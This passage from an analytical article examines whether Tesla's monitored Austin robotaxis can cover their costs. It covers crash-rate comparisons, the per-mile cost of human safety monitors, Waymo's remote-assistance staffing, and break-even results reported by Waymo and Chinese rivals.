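The type of road also favours the human drivers. Tesla's Austin cars worked mainly on city streets, while the average American's mileage includes a lot of highway driving, where there are fewer junctions and obstacles. Leaving out crashes that other people caused would also improve Tesla's figures, but the comparison would be fair only if the human figures left them out too, and they don't.

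The taxi row suggests the opposite. A robotaxi replaces a professional driver, so a professional's record is arguably the right standard, but a reliable one is hard to find. The "third less often" figure comes from a 20-year-old New York study. In July 2026 a report from Hunter College in New York put the city's for-hire drivers at about 14 times safer than its average driver, but the college's researchers withdrew their safety analysis within days because of discrepancies in the data. Tesla's own baseline has critics too. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) alleged "serious statistical problems" in the company's safety claims generally.

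Even after these corrections, the monitored cars were probably involved in more collisions per mile than ordinary drivers are. A rate three or four times as high is easier to defend than one nine times as high, and most of the collisions happened at low speed.

### Why the crash record can't settle Stephenson's claim

None of these rates shows what the software would have done alone. When a monitor stops the car before it hits something, there is no crash to report. If Tesla's monitors had prevented one crash for each one that happened, the software by itself would have crashed about once every 29,000 miles, and the crash reports would be the same. Human intervention can also make the software look worse than it is. The two teleoperator crashes happened because a person took over, and a nervous monitor may stop a car that was about to stop anyway.

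A lack of interventions is just as hard to interpret. The software may have made no mistakes, or only mistakes that happened to be harmless. The monitor may also have been looking elsewhere, or been unable to do much in time from the passenger seat.

To find out, Tesla would have to work out, probably in simulation, what the car would have done without each intervention. The more direct method is to remove the safety driver and count the crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight such crashes in the Cybercab's first two months in service.

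### Capability and confidence

Stephenson has a good reply to anyone who calls a car autonomous only when its front seat is empty, which is that the car must be able to drive itself before the monitor leaves. Otherwise, no company could responsibly remove the monitor. When Tesla gave its first public rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026, the cars were presumably running much the same software as the day before. If they could drive themselves on 22 January, they could also do so on 21 January, and removing the monitor changed only the staffing. California's permits also require a company to test with a safety driver before it tests without one.

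This is right, but it is easiest to apply in hindsight. It doesn't show which of the cars that still carry monitors are ready to run without them.

Black's answer is strongest here because Tesla can see every intervention, near miss and simulation result, and investors can't. When Tesla removes the monitor, it risks its money and reputation on that private information. In Texas it also receives the car's traffic citations, and the state can suspend its authorisation if the cars endanger the public. A company whose internal records looked bad would be reluctant to accept those risks, so removing the monitor gives investors evidence about those records that "zero notable incidents" does not.

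Tesla has tried to develop a driver-assistance system into full self-driving, a route that Waymo calls a "false summit", as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argues that with weak sensors, safety improves for a while and then "flattens out way too early". If so, a steadily improving record with monitors aboard doesn't show that the software will ever be good enough to run without them. Waymo competes with Tesla and has an interest in justifying its own expensive sensors. Tesla's unsupervised rides are some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view.

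Confidence isn't the same as capability, however, and a company needs much less confidence in its software to take the monitors out of 20 cars than to run thousands without them. In the first half of 2026, Tesla averaged about 14,600 unsupervised miles a week. Even at the monitored fleet's rate of one crash per 57,000 miles, it would have one crash about every four weeks, probably at low speed, which Tesla could tolerate. Waymo covers roughly 380,000 driverless miles a day, and at the same rate it would have six or seven crashes every day.

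## How much does a safety monitor add to the cost of a mile?

A safety monitor added about $3.50 to the cost of every mile driven with a paying rider, on assumptions that mostly favour Tesla. Around the time Black made his argument, a five-mile ride in Austin brought in $2 a mile. Outsiders can only approximate the pay, speeds and empty mileage behind the $3.50 estimate.

### From an hourly wage to a cost per mile

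Tesla pays monitors by the hour, while riders pay mostly by the mile. Converting one into the other takes two divisions:

- Monitor cost per mile = loaded hourly wage ÷ average miles covered per hour of service
- Monitor cost per paid mile = monitor cost per mile ÷ share of miles that are paid

The loaded wage is the hourly wage plus payroll taxes, benefits and other employment costs. The average miles per hour is much lower than the speed a rider would see on the screen because it includes time spent at traffic lights, at the kerb and waiting for a customer. The second division accounts for empty driving, since only paid miles bring in money to cover the monitor's cost.

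The formula assumes that the monitor spends every paid hour in a working car, but monitors also take breaks, carry out inspections and write reports. Tesla's job adverts mention six to eight hours of driving a day. If a monitor is paid for eight hours and rides for six, each hour of service costs a third more than the formula gives.

### What Tesla pays a monitor

Tesla calls its safety monitors AI Safety Operators. Its advert for the job in San Francisco, *AI Safety Operator*, offers $25.25 to $34 an hour, plus 10% to 15% for afternoon and night shifts. Austin pay may be lower, since San Francisco is expensive and the advertised job involves driving, but national figures suggest it isn't much lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the average wage in transportation and material moving at $24.87 an hour in March 2026, so $25 is a reasonable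 guess for Austin.

Benefits bring the total cost of the same transport workers to $36.50 an hour, 47% more than their wages. How much to add for monitors depends on whether they work full time. Across private industry, the June figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) work out at an extra 46% for full-time workers and 25% for part-time ones. Labour is somewhat cheaper in the South, which includes Texas. Rosanes's *One in three employer compensation dollars now goes to benefits* puts benefits there at 28.4% of compensation, equivalent to adding 40% to wages.

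Tesla seems to have hired both kinds of worker in Austin. Its *AI Safety Operator (Part Time)* (2026) advertised a part-time post there in January 2026, and its *AI Safety Operator* (2026) advertised another that month with paid holidays and a retirement plan. A June advert for the same job in Chicago, also titled *AI Safety Operator*, offers full-time employees medical cover from their first day. For a full-time monitor with those benefits, Tesla's costs on top of the wage are probably closer to 46% of the wage than 25%.

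The example below uses 25% anyway, which makes a monitor's hour cost $31.25. A monitored car that loses money at that labour cost would lose more with full-time staff. The example also leaves out Tesla's premium for late shifts, because the government figures already count overtime and shift premiums as benefits, and adding Tesla's in full would count some of it twice.

### How far a car gets in an hour

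Speed is harder to estimate than pay. *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday*, Live in the Future's cost comparison of Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, assumes that a robotaxi works 16 hours a day and averages 15 miles an hour, including idling, pickups and repositioning. It calls its assumptions generous.

Waymo's mileage suggests that they are. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, or about 557,000 a day, well above the 380,000 used in the earlier crash comparison. With the 3,500 cars in Black's figures, Waymo would have averaged 159 miles per car per day, or 10 miles an hour over a 16-hour day. Waymo may have had fewer cars that spring, but even with 3,000 the average would be less than 12 miles an hour.

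The weakest input is the share of miles that are paid, which the example assumes is 60%. Waymo's figures are consistent with that if its average trip was short. When it was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week, Waymo drove 7.8 miles per ride, including empty miles. If its average trip was 4.5 miles, like Tesla's on launch day, 58% of its miles were paid. The share would be 64% for an average trip of 5 miles and 83% for 6.5 miles.

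### A worked example

With these inputs, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A $25 wage plus 25% is $31.25 an hour.
2. At 15 miles an hour, the monitor costs $2.08 a mile.
3. With 60% of miles paid, that is $3.47 a paid mile.
4. A five-mile ride therefore has to cover $17.36 for the monitor.

If a monitor costs $36.50 an hour, the average for a transport worker, instead of $31.25, the monitor adds $4.06 to each paid mile, or about $20 to a five-mile ride.

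A car that runs 16 hours a day needs 5,840 staffed hours a year, or nearly three full-time jobs. Monitors for that car cost $182,500 a year at $31.25 an hour and about $213,000 at $36.50. If the car kept to the original Austin hours of 6 a.m. to midnight every day, monitors would cost about $205,000 even at the lower rate. Live in the Future's *Tesla Has 30 Robotaxis. Waymo Has 3,000* estimates that a Model Y robotaxi costs about $45,000 to buy, so a year of monitors costs about four times as much as the car.

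The annual figure is more reliable than the cost per mile because it doesn't depend on speed or demand. Tesla owes the monitors $182,500 a year whether the car covers 87,600 miles, as it would at 15 miles an hour, or half as many. Slow traffic and low demand raise the cost per mile only because the same wages are spread over fewer miles.

### What riders paid in Austin

Tesla's fares rose during the service's first year. Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Prices Jump in Austin* (2026) reports that on 7 March 2026 the company raised the base fare from $1 to $3.25 and kept the charge per mile at $1. Demand was high, and riders had recently been waiting 10 to 15 minutes for a car. By July, within weeks of Black's exchange with Stephenson, the fare was $3.00 plus $1.40 a mile.

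The Model Y fare was still the same in early September, according to *Tesla Cybercab startet in Austin* (Schock, 2026). Schock compares a $12.10 Model Y trip, which was 6.5 miles long by that formula, with the same trip in a Cybercab, which cost $7.77. The Cybercab discount has little bearing on monitored rides, because those took place in the Model Y.

| Period | Austin fare | Five-mile ride | Shortfall against a $17.36 monitor cost |
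|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, June 2025 | $4.20 flat | $4.20 | $13.16 |
| Just before 7 March 2026 | $1.00 plus $1.00 a mile | $6.00 | $11.36 |
| From 7 March 2026 | $3.25 plus $1.00 a mile | $8.25 | $9.11 |
| July to September 2026, Model Y | $3.00 plus $1.40 a mile | $10.00 | $7.36 |

The shortfall reflects only the cost of the monitor, not electricity, cleaning, insurance or the car. The fare increases cut the shortfall by almost half, but even the highest fare didn't cover the monitor's cost.

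Short trips bring in more per mile, because the base fare makes up more of the price. A two-mile ride at the July fare cost $5.80, or $2.90 a mile, while a ten-mile ride cost $1.70 a mile. The fare would match the monitor's cost of $3.47 a mile on a trip of about a mile and a half. But a car giving very short rides also spends more of its day driving to the next rider and waiting at the kerb, so the monitor would cost more per paid mile too.

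### A check by the day

Counting rides avoids having to guess a speed. From the fleet and ride figures that Benzinga attributed to Black, each Tesla gave about 14 rides a day and each Waymo about 20. At $10 a ride, a Tesla would earn $140 a day, or $200 if it were as busy as a Waymo. A monitor costs $500 for 16 hours aboard and $250 for a single eight-hour shift, both more than the car would earn in a day.

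Live in the Future's article on the two fleets assumes a busier Tesla that gives 24 rides and takes in $240 a day, which still doesn't cover one monitor's shift. The article also assumes the car drives only 120 miles a day. Twenty-four five-mile rides would use all of those miles, leaving none for the drive to each pickup.

The car would need 50 rides at $10 each to pay for monitors over a 16-hour day, or one ride every 19 minutes, including the time to reach each rider.

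Given these daily figures, $3.47 a paid mile is probably too low. That estimate is based on a car that averages 15 miles an hour for 16 hours, with 60% of its miles paid. Such a car would give about 29 five-mile rides a day, twice as many as Black's figures imply for Tesla. With 14 five-mile rides a day, $500 of monitors' pay adds $7.14 to the cost of each paid mile. With 20 rides, as at Waymo, it would add $5.

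The two methods would nearly agree if a Tesla gave all 14 rides during one eight-hour shift, because the monitor would then cost $3.57 a paid mile, close to the figure in the worked example. Some Austin cars may well have worked such short days. Black's figures are also for cars without onboard staff, and monitored cars may have been busier or quieter.

Tesla could also have saved on wages by sending out monitored cars only at busy times. The waits of 10 to 15 minutes in March suggest there were enough customers to keep the cars occupied. But an hour of a monitor's time costs slightly more than three $10 fares, and even with plenty of customers, three five-mile rides an hour would be hard to complete in slow rush-hour traffic.

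### Why 46 cents a mile is too low

Live in the Future's comparison of the three companies puts the monitor's cost at $0.46 a mile, less than a quarter of the $2.08 in the worked example. The estimate divides a $40,000 salary by 87,600 miles, the distance a car covers in a year at 15 miles an hour for 16 hours a day.

The mistake is counting only one salary for a car that runs 16 hours a day, all year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, but the car in this calculation is in service for 5,840. For one person to be aboard for all 87,600 miles, the car would have to average about 44 miles an hour throughout every shift, including waiting time, which is impossible in city service. Live in the Future's other article describes Tesla's cars driving through downtown traffic at 35 miles an hour, and even a car that held that speed all day without stopping would fall short of that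 average.

Highways might have raised the average, but Tesla's robotaxis still could not use them in September 2026. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rider whose short trip took more than an hour as a result.

The article's own inputs are enough to correct its estimate. It assumes a monitor is in the car during all operating hours. Paying $40,000 for 2,000 hours works out to $20 an hour, so 5,840 operating hours cost $116,800. That is $1.33 a mile, or $1.67 with 25% added for payroll taxes and benefits. If 60% of miles are paid, the $1.33 becomes $2.22 per paid mile, which is more than the fare per mile on a five-mile ride.

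The correction strengthens one of the article's conclusions and overturns another. According to the article, the monitor costs more than the car, insurance, electricity and maintenance combined, which it puts at $0.28 a mile. At the corrected $1.33 a mile, the monitor costs nearly five times that total.

But the article also concludes that a monitored Tesla covers its marginal costs, by comparing a total of $0.74 a mile with a fare of about $3. The corrected total is $1.61 a mile. Tesla's Austin fare on a five-mile ride was $2 a paid mile, or $1.20 for each mile driven if 40% of the miles were empty. At that rate, the monitored car loses about $0.41 a mile.

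### What would make a monitored car break even?

In the worked example, the car drives 15 miles in an hour, nine of them paid, and earns $18, while the monitor costs $31.25. Live in the Future's article on the two fleets estimates that a Model Y's insurance, charging, maintenance and cleaning cost $15,825 a year, excluding the car itself. At 120 miles a day, this is about $0.36 a mile, or $5.42 an hour at 15 miles an hour. That would leave Tesla $12.58 an hour for the monitor's pay, taxes and benefits, enough for a wage of about $10 an hour.

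Doubling the loaded wage doubles the cost per paid mile, while doubling the average speed or the paid share halves it. The three inputs differ in how uncertain they are. Each of the first three rows in the table below changes one input and keeps the others as they were in the worked example. The low wage is $20 with 25% added, and the high wage is the top of Tesla's San Francisco range with 46% added.

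| Input | Favourable value | Monitor cost per paid mile | Unfavourable value | Monitor cost per paid mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded wage | $25 | $2.78 | $50 | $5.56 |
| Average miles per hour | 20 | $2.60 | 10 | $5.21 |
| Share of miles paid | 80% | $2.60 | 50% | $4.17 |
| All three together | As above | $1.56 | As above | $10.00 |

The wage and the speed matter most, because each could plausibly vary by a factor of two. No single favourable value would bring the monitor's cost down to the $2 fare. The average speed would have to reach 26 miles an hour for the fare to cover the monitor, and about 37 to cover the other operating costs as well. Even with a paying rider aboard for every mile, the monitor would cost $2.08 a mile.

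A monitored car comes close to breaking even only when labour is cheap, traffic is fast and the car drives few empty miles. The monitor then costs $1.56 per paid mile and other operating costs add about $0.45, for a total of $2.01 against a $2 fare. With the lower running costs in Live in the Future's three-company comparison, Tesla would make about 9 cents a paid mile even after paying for the car.

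A car that averages 20 miles an hour for 16 hours a day, with 80% of its miles paid, would give 51 five-mile rides a day. Waymo, with far more customers and no monitors to pay, gave about 20 rides a day per car. For any realistic number of rides, Black was right that a monitored car could not cover its costs at Tesla's Austin fares.

To cover a monitored car's operating costs by raising the fare instead, Tesla would have had to charge $4.07 a paid mile in the worked example, or about $20 for five miles, twice what it charged in July. Live in the Future puts the "comfort" tier of American ride-hailing, which costs more than a standard ride, at $2.80 to $3.50 a mile. Fewer people would have taken the ride at a fare higher than that of a premium service with a human driver.

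Ordinary ride-hailing works at those prices even though it also has a person in every car. One difference is that Tesla pays its monitors for the whole shift, while Uber and Lyft drivers generally earn money from trips and so bear much of the cost of waiting themselves.

A better argument in Tesla's favour is that monitors also do testing work. Their duties in the San Francisco and Chicago adverts include collecting camera and audio data for testing and training, and writing detailed daily reports. If Tesla would have hired test staff anyway, part of the monitors' pay is a research cost, and $18 an hour in fares covers more than half of a $31.25 hourly wage that Tesla would otherwise have paid with no revenue. Charging passengers during a test programme is therefore reasonable. But this doesn't justify adding more monitored cars than Tesla needs for testing, because each one loses money at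 these fares.

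## Do driverless rivals really cost less to run?

By rough outside estimates, a Waymo costs about a fifth as much per mile to operate as a Tesla with a monitor aboard. Waymo still pays people to help its cars, clean them and recover them when they get stuck, but each worker can serve many cars. The evidence for Black's claim is much stronger for Waymo than for Zoox and Apollo Go, the other two rivals he named.

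### How many cars can one remote worker cover?

A monitor's whole wage is a cost of one car, while a company can divide a remote worker's wage among several:

- Remote cost per mile = loaded hourly wage ÷ (cars per worker × average miles per hour)

The table uses the same $31.25 an hour and 15 miles an hour as the monitor's worked example, and again assumes that 60% of miles are paid.

| Cars per worker | Cost per mile | Cost per five-mile ride |
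|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.08 | $17.36 |
| 3 | $0.69 | $5.79 |
| 10 | $0.21 | $1.74 |
| 20 | $0.10 | $0.87 |
| 40 | $0.05 | $0.43 |

Going from one car per worker to 20 cuts labour costs by $1.98 a mile, while going from 20 to 40 cuts them by only another five cents. A rival therefore doesn't need an exceptionally high ratio of cars to workers to have much lower labour costs than a monitored Tesla.

Waymo's ratio is near the bottom of the table. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published in February, the company said it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It also gave weekly totals of more than 4 million miles and 400,000 rides, which allow a more direct calculation:

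1. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week.
2. At $31.25 an hour, they cost $367,500.
3. Over 4 million miles, that is about nine cents a mile, or 92 cents a ride.

The formula gives only five cents a mile for one agent per 43 cars because it assumes that every car covers 15 miles for each hour an agent works. Waymo's cars averaged about 190 miles a day, or eight miles an hour around the clock, since they spend part of the day parked or charging while the agents stay on duty. A better estimate is therefore nine cents a mile, which is less than a twentieth of what a monitor costs.

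Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that about half of its agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines, where pay is lower. The letter is in the same file as Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the reply from a driverless-truck company. Nine cents is therefore probably too high for the agents' own pay, though it leaves out their supervisors, trainers and offices. In his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Markey objects to the overseas staff, partly because they hold Philippine driving licences. If Congress made Waymo move those jobs to the United States, the cost would rise only to about the nine cents already calculated with an American wage.

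Waymo can manage with so few agents because they don't watch the cars. When a situation is ambiguous, the software sends a request to a shared pool of agents. An available agent answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean. Waymo says the software resolves most requests itself before an agent replies.

Staffing therefore depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies Markey asked refused to disclose. California's regulator has since published partial data for Waymo. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the state between July and September 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter. Waymo told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" requests per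 mile over time. Two quarters are too few to contradict that, but the unchanged rate suggests that Waymo will need more agents as its mileage grows. At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty.

If the California rate applied to the whole fleet in February, Waymo's cars made about 19,600 such stops a week, fewer than two for each hour an agent worked. Since a typical exchange lasts seconds, the agents must either handle many requests that don't involve a stop or spend much of their time waiting. Some waiting is unavoidable, because a car blocking a junction needs an immediate answer. A larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare agents, since its requests are unlikely to come all at once.

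Tesla's fleet is too small to benefit much from this. In its reply to Markey, Tesla did not say how many people work in its two remote centres, in Austin and Palo Alto. If each centre had just one person on duty for the 26 cars active in Texas in June, the cost would be 16 cents a mile, nearly twice Waymo's. Tesla would pay this even for the cars with monitors.

Tesla's remote operators also have more to do than Waymo's. Both work through a queue of requests, but Tesla's operators can, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 miles an hour. Driving remotely takes one person's full attention, though it may save the cost of sending someone out to move the car. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February it had used this only in training.

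Zoox employs all of its remote staff, whom it calls tacticians, at several centres in the United States. It didn't give a ratio either, but it said in its letter that when the tacticians are too busy, it can bring in more of them, move work to another centre, or make fewer robotaxis available. Having too few remote staff can therefore reduce a company's fare revenue as well as delay its passengers.

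The best available figure for Apollo Go comes from an old industry-wide rule. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, though they have since loosened this. At American wages, that ratio would cost 69 cents a mile, a third of the cost of a monitor. Chinese wages are lower, but that reduces the cost of both the operator and the monitor. Apollo Go probably saved on labour even under the old rule, but less than Waymo did.

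### Does a cheaper car make up for the monitor?

Tesla builds its own cars and relies on cameras, while Waymo buys cars from other manufacturers and adds lidar (laser scanning) and radar. The Cybercab's price of about $30,000 is well below Black's estimates for Waymo's vehicles, which Shaikh reported. To compare these prices with a monitor's wage, the table divides each one by 438,000 miles, the distance driven in five years at 87,600 miles a year. Zoox's price comes from Live in the Future.

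| Vehicle | Estimated price | Price per mile | Extra per mile compared with a Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar | $150,000 to $200,000 | $0.34 to $0.46 | $0.27 to $0.39 |
| Zoox's pod | $125,000 | $0.29 | $0.22 |
| Waymo's Ojai | $75,000 | $0.17 | $0.10 |
| Waymo's Ioniq 5 | $50,000 | $0.11 | $0.05 |
| Tesla's Cybercab | $30,000 | $0.07 | – |

The $45,000 gap between the Ojai and the Cybercab would pay for 1,440 hours of a monitor's time, so if the car ran 16 hours a day, Tesla would use up its saving on the vehicle in 90 days. To offset five years of monitoring, a rival's car would have to cost over $900,000 more than Tesla's, a far larger difference than even the old Jaguar's.

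Using the Cybercab in this comparison also favors Tesla, because the monitored cars in Austin were Model Ys. A Model Y costs about $45,000, which reduces Tesla's saving compared with an Ojai to $30,000, or seven cents a mile.

If both cars lasted only 200,000 miles, the price gap between the Ojai and the Cybercab would grow to 23 cents a mile. A company that borrowed the extra $45,000 at 9% a year would also pay about $4,050 in interest in the first year, or nearly five cents a mile. Neither change brings the gap close to $2.08 a mile.

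Once Tesla removes the monitor, though, an advantage of ten cents a mile is useful. If passengers pay for 60% of the miles driven, it comes to about 86 cents on a five-mile ride, which cost $10 in a Model Y that July. Tesla could keep that as profit or use it to undercut Waymo. Tesla's advantage over the Ioniq 5 is less than half as large.

### What it takes to keep a driverless fleet running

Remote agents are only a small part of Waymo's workforce. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said their number "pales in comparison" to the local jobs that its operations create, including mechanics, electricians, builders, security guards, facilities managers and the staff who get cars ready for passengers. Someone has to clean each robotaxi, charge it and check it for damage, and a driverless car has no monitor aboard to notice when a passenger leaves a mess.

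Contractors do some of this work. In July 2025 The Road to Autonomy's *Robotaxi Stays in the Picture* described a visit to Waymo's Austin depot, run by a contractor named AVomo. The depot had 36 chargers and about a dozen loading bays, and the visitors guessed that it could support 500 to 1,000 cars with enough power. The upper figure looks optimistic, since 1,000 cars sharing 36 chargers would get about 52 minutes each a day. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin around the turn of the year, so it was probably paying for more space than it needed. As the fleet grows, the rent and the managers' salaries will add less to the cost of each mile.

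Tesla may have an advantage here. The same visitors counted roughly 68 stalls in Austin's network of Superchargers, Tesla's public fast chargers, and suggested that attendants could clean the robotaxis while they charged. Tesla would then need fewer depots, but it would still have to pay the attendants, and the robotaxis would compete with Tesla's customers for stalls at busy times.

Recovering a stuck or damaged car is another expense. Waymo has a special team in the United States that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. A monitor could deal with some of these problems on the spot. For example, a monitor in the driver's seat could move a car when the software fails to.

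Waymo also pays people to sit in cars, though not on its driverless rides. Professional drivers check its technology, and it has to map and test each new area before carrying passengers there without a driver. A growing company does a lot of this work. The area listed in Waymo's California filing grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298 in a single quarter, although Hubbard cautions that this reflects Waymo's intentions more than its actual growth. The drivers' wages are a cost of expansion, so they would normally be left out of the cost of an ordinary ride.

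### Adding up the cost of a mile

Live in the Future has estimated most of the running costs for Zoox, Waymo and Tesla. The table keeps those estimates but uses $2.08 for the monitor and separates operating cost from the cost of the vehicle.

| Cost per mile | Zoox | Waymo's Ojai | Tesla's Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | $0.17 | $0.17 | $0.06 |
| Insurance | $0.17 | $0.17 | $0.11 |
| Remote operations | $0.06 | $0.06 | $0.00 |
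| Electricity | $0.04 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Monitor | – | – | $2.08 |
| Operating cost | $0.44 | $0.44 | $2.29 |
| Vehicle | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.07 |
| Total | $0.69 | $0.64 | $2.36 |

On these figures, a monitored Tesla costs about five times as much to operate as a Waymo. With the cost of the vehicles included, it costs a little under four times as much.

The estimates are rough because Waymo and Zoox don't publish their maintenance costs or what they pay for each vehicle. Live in the Future used analysts' reports and industry benchmarks and gave no separate figures for cleaning, depots, roadside response or mapping. Tesla needs most of these too, but Waymo may spend more on them.

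For Black to be wrong, the costs missing from the estimates would have to be at least $1.85 a mile higher for Waymo than for Tesla, which is the gap in their estimated operating costs. At Waymo's February rate of 208 million miles a year, that is about $385 million, enough to employ some 6,200 full-time workers at $31.25 an hour. Waymo would need about two more support workers per car than Tesla has, beyond the mechanics and remote agents already in the estimates. Waymo says it is creating "thousands of jobs", so the missing costs could be large. But those jobs include construction and testing, and a monitored Tesla also needs cleaners and chargers, so the missing costs seem unlikely to close the whole gap.

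The comparison without a monitor is much less certain. Live in the Future puts Tesla's total at 28 cents a mile, less than half of Waymo's, but the estimate assumes that Tesla spends nothing on remote operations. If both companies spent nine cents a mile on them, Tesla's total would be 37 cents and Waymo's would be 67 cents. More than half of that 30-cent difference comes from Tesla's lower maintenance and insurance costs.

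The insurance estimate is the more doubtful of these. Live in the Future expects Tesla to pay less because insurers have more than a decade of data on its cars. Most of that data comes from cars driven by people, so it is a poor guide to how often the software will crash on its own. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, offers better evidence of what insurers reward. Its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), report that the premium for each of its newest robotaxis fell 19% on renewal, which the company attributed to its safety record. The premium was about 40% of that for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. If American insurers behave similarly, Waymo's much longer driverless record could get it cheaper insurance than Tesla's.

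Empty driving raises each of these costs per paid mile. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. The paid share therefore fell from about 59%, close to the 60% in the worked examples, to about 52%. Waymo drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, cars may have been preparing for new areas, or Waymo may still have been recovering from a pause in its motorway service.

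With 52% of miles paid, Waymo's cost of 64 cents a mile becomes $1.23 a paid mile. Live in the Future compared the 64 cents with a fare of $3 a mile, as if every mile were paid. Allowing for the empty miles cuts Waymo's margin by about 60%, to 92 cents for each mile driven. The margin would still be positive at the $2 a mile that Tesla was charging for a five-mile ride in July. Empty miles are far more expensive for a monitored Tesla, because the company also has to pay the monitor for them. If the car drove as many empty miles as Waymo's, Tesla would have to charge $4.00 a paid mile to cover the monitor alone.

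The Zoox estimate is the least reliable. It assumes that Zoox's cars are as busy as Waymo's, but Zoox had only 64 vehicles on public roads and was not due to charge its first passengers until August 2026, several weeks after Black named it. Its factory can build 10,000 vehicles a year, but its federal exemption allows only 2,500. Because Zoox had so few cars on the road to share the cost of its remote centres and depots, its actual operating cost per mile may have been as high as a monitored Tesla's.

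### What Waymo's revenue and losses show

A company can make money on each ride and still lose billions. The fare may cover electricity, cleaning and the car, but the company also has to pay engineers, open new cities and repay its lenders.

Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo. It includes them in Other Bets, a division that also sells internet services and holds several smaller businesses. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. The division lost about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue.

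Those totals are a poor guide to Waymo's finances. The division's revenue grew only 8% in a year, while Waymo's rides in California grew 53%, so other businesses must account for a good part of the revenue. The losses can't be divided between Waymo and those businesses either. The revenue and the loss imply costs of about $2.4 billion for the quarter. Waymo was driving about 50 million miles a quarter, which would have cost $32 million at 64 cents a mile, little more than 1% of the total. The rest could be research, expansion, other businesses or running costs that Live in the Future missed. The accounts are consistent with Waymo either earning a healthy margin or losing money on each ride.

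Live in the Future has also divided the losses it attributes to Waymo by all the rides Waymo has ever given, which comes to roughly $250 a ride. Most of that money went on developing the software, which Waymo won't have to pay for again with each new ride, so the figure isn't the cost of another ride. But investors can't ignore development altogether, because Waymo is still spending heavily on it.

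Outside investors and lenders are paying for some of the expansion. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it took out a $5 billion loan, its first. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company intends to use some of the loan to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. At Black's price for the Ojai, 16,000 more cars would cost $1.2 billion.

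*‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that Waymo will pay 5.25 percentage points more than the benchmark interest rate on its loan. On $5 billion, that extra interest is about $262 million a year. If 4,000 cars kept driving 190 miles a day each, the extra interest would come to 94 cents a mile, more than Live in the Future's whole estimate for running a Waymo and buying the car. With 20,000 equally busy cars, it would be 19 cents. Waymo doesn't need to grow to keep its cost advantage over a monitored Tesla, but its chance of making a profit depends on finding enough passengers to keep five times as many cars busy.

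### Break-even in Guangzhou and Shenzhen

Chinese companies have published more direct evidence that driverless rides can pay for themselves. Pony.ai says its robotaxis now make money per vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and its competitor WeRide says the same of its own robotaxis in Guangzhou. Both announcements came with results for the third quarter of 2026, which 刘 (2026) compared in *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？*.

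Pony.ai's definition is fairly demanding. It sets the income from rides against seven costs:

- depreciation of the vehicle
- electricity for charging
- pay for remote assistants and ground staff
- cleaning, repairs and maintenance
- insurance
- parking
- network communications

Depreciation makes up about half of the total, so everything else, including remote assistants, ground staff, electricity and insurance, costs about as much as the car itself. For a monitored Tesla, labour alone costs far more than the car. Pony.ai has also cut the cost of its vehicles, and the parts for its latest self-driving kit cost 70% less than before, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026).

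Per-vehicle break-even leaves out the costs of head-office research, launches in new cities and expansion abroad, as 虎嗅网 points out, and these are large. Pony.ai's revenue for the quarter was $44.6 million, and it spent about $60 million on research and development alone. Its operating loss was $68.7 million, only slightly less than a year before. WeRide also spent more on research than it earned in revenue, and lost about $46 million.

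WeRide's result covers only a small part of its business, because more than 90% of its robotaxi revenue comes from outside China. Its Chinese cars averaged 21 orders a day, about the same as Waymo's 20 and 50% more than the 14 implied by Black's figures for Tesla. A fleet in a quieter city with the same depot and remote staff might not break even.

Abroad, both companies avoid some of the costs by selling cars to local partners. Pony.ai's partners also pay for the depots and for the use of its software. WeRide takes a share of the income from its cars' mileage for about six years. Its finance chief, Li Xuan, says this is profitable for both the company and its partners. Selling cars brings in money immediately, but the partners will buy more only if the rides earn enough to cover the vehicles they have already bought.

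The Chinese rival Black named is Baidu's Apollo Go, not Pony.ai or WeRide. Apollo Go was operating in 30 cities by October 2026, but a service can expand quickly while losing money on every car. Pony.ai and WeRide show that a Chinese robotaxi can cover its own costs without an employee aboard, which makes Black's claim about Apollo Go plausible. Baidu would have to publish a breakdown like theirs to confirm it.

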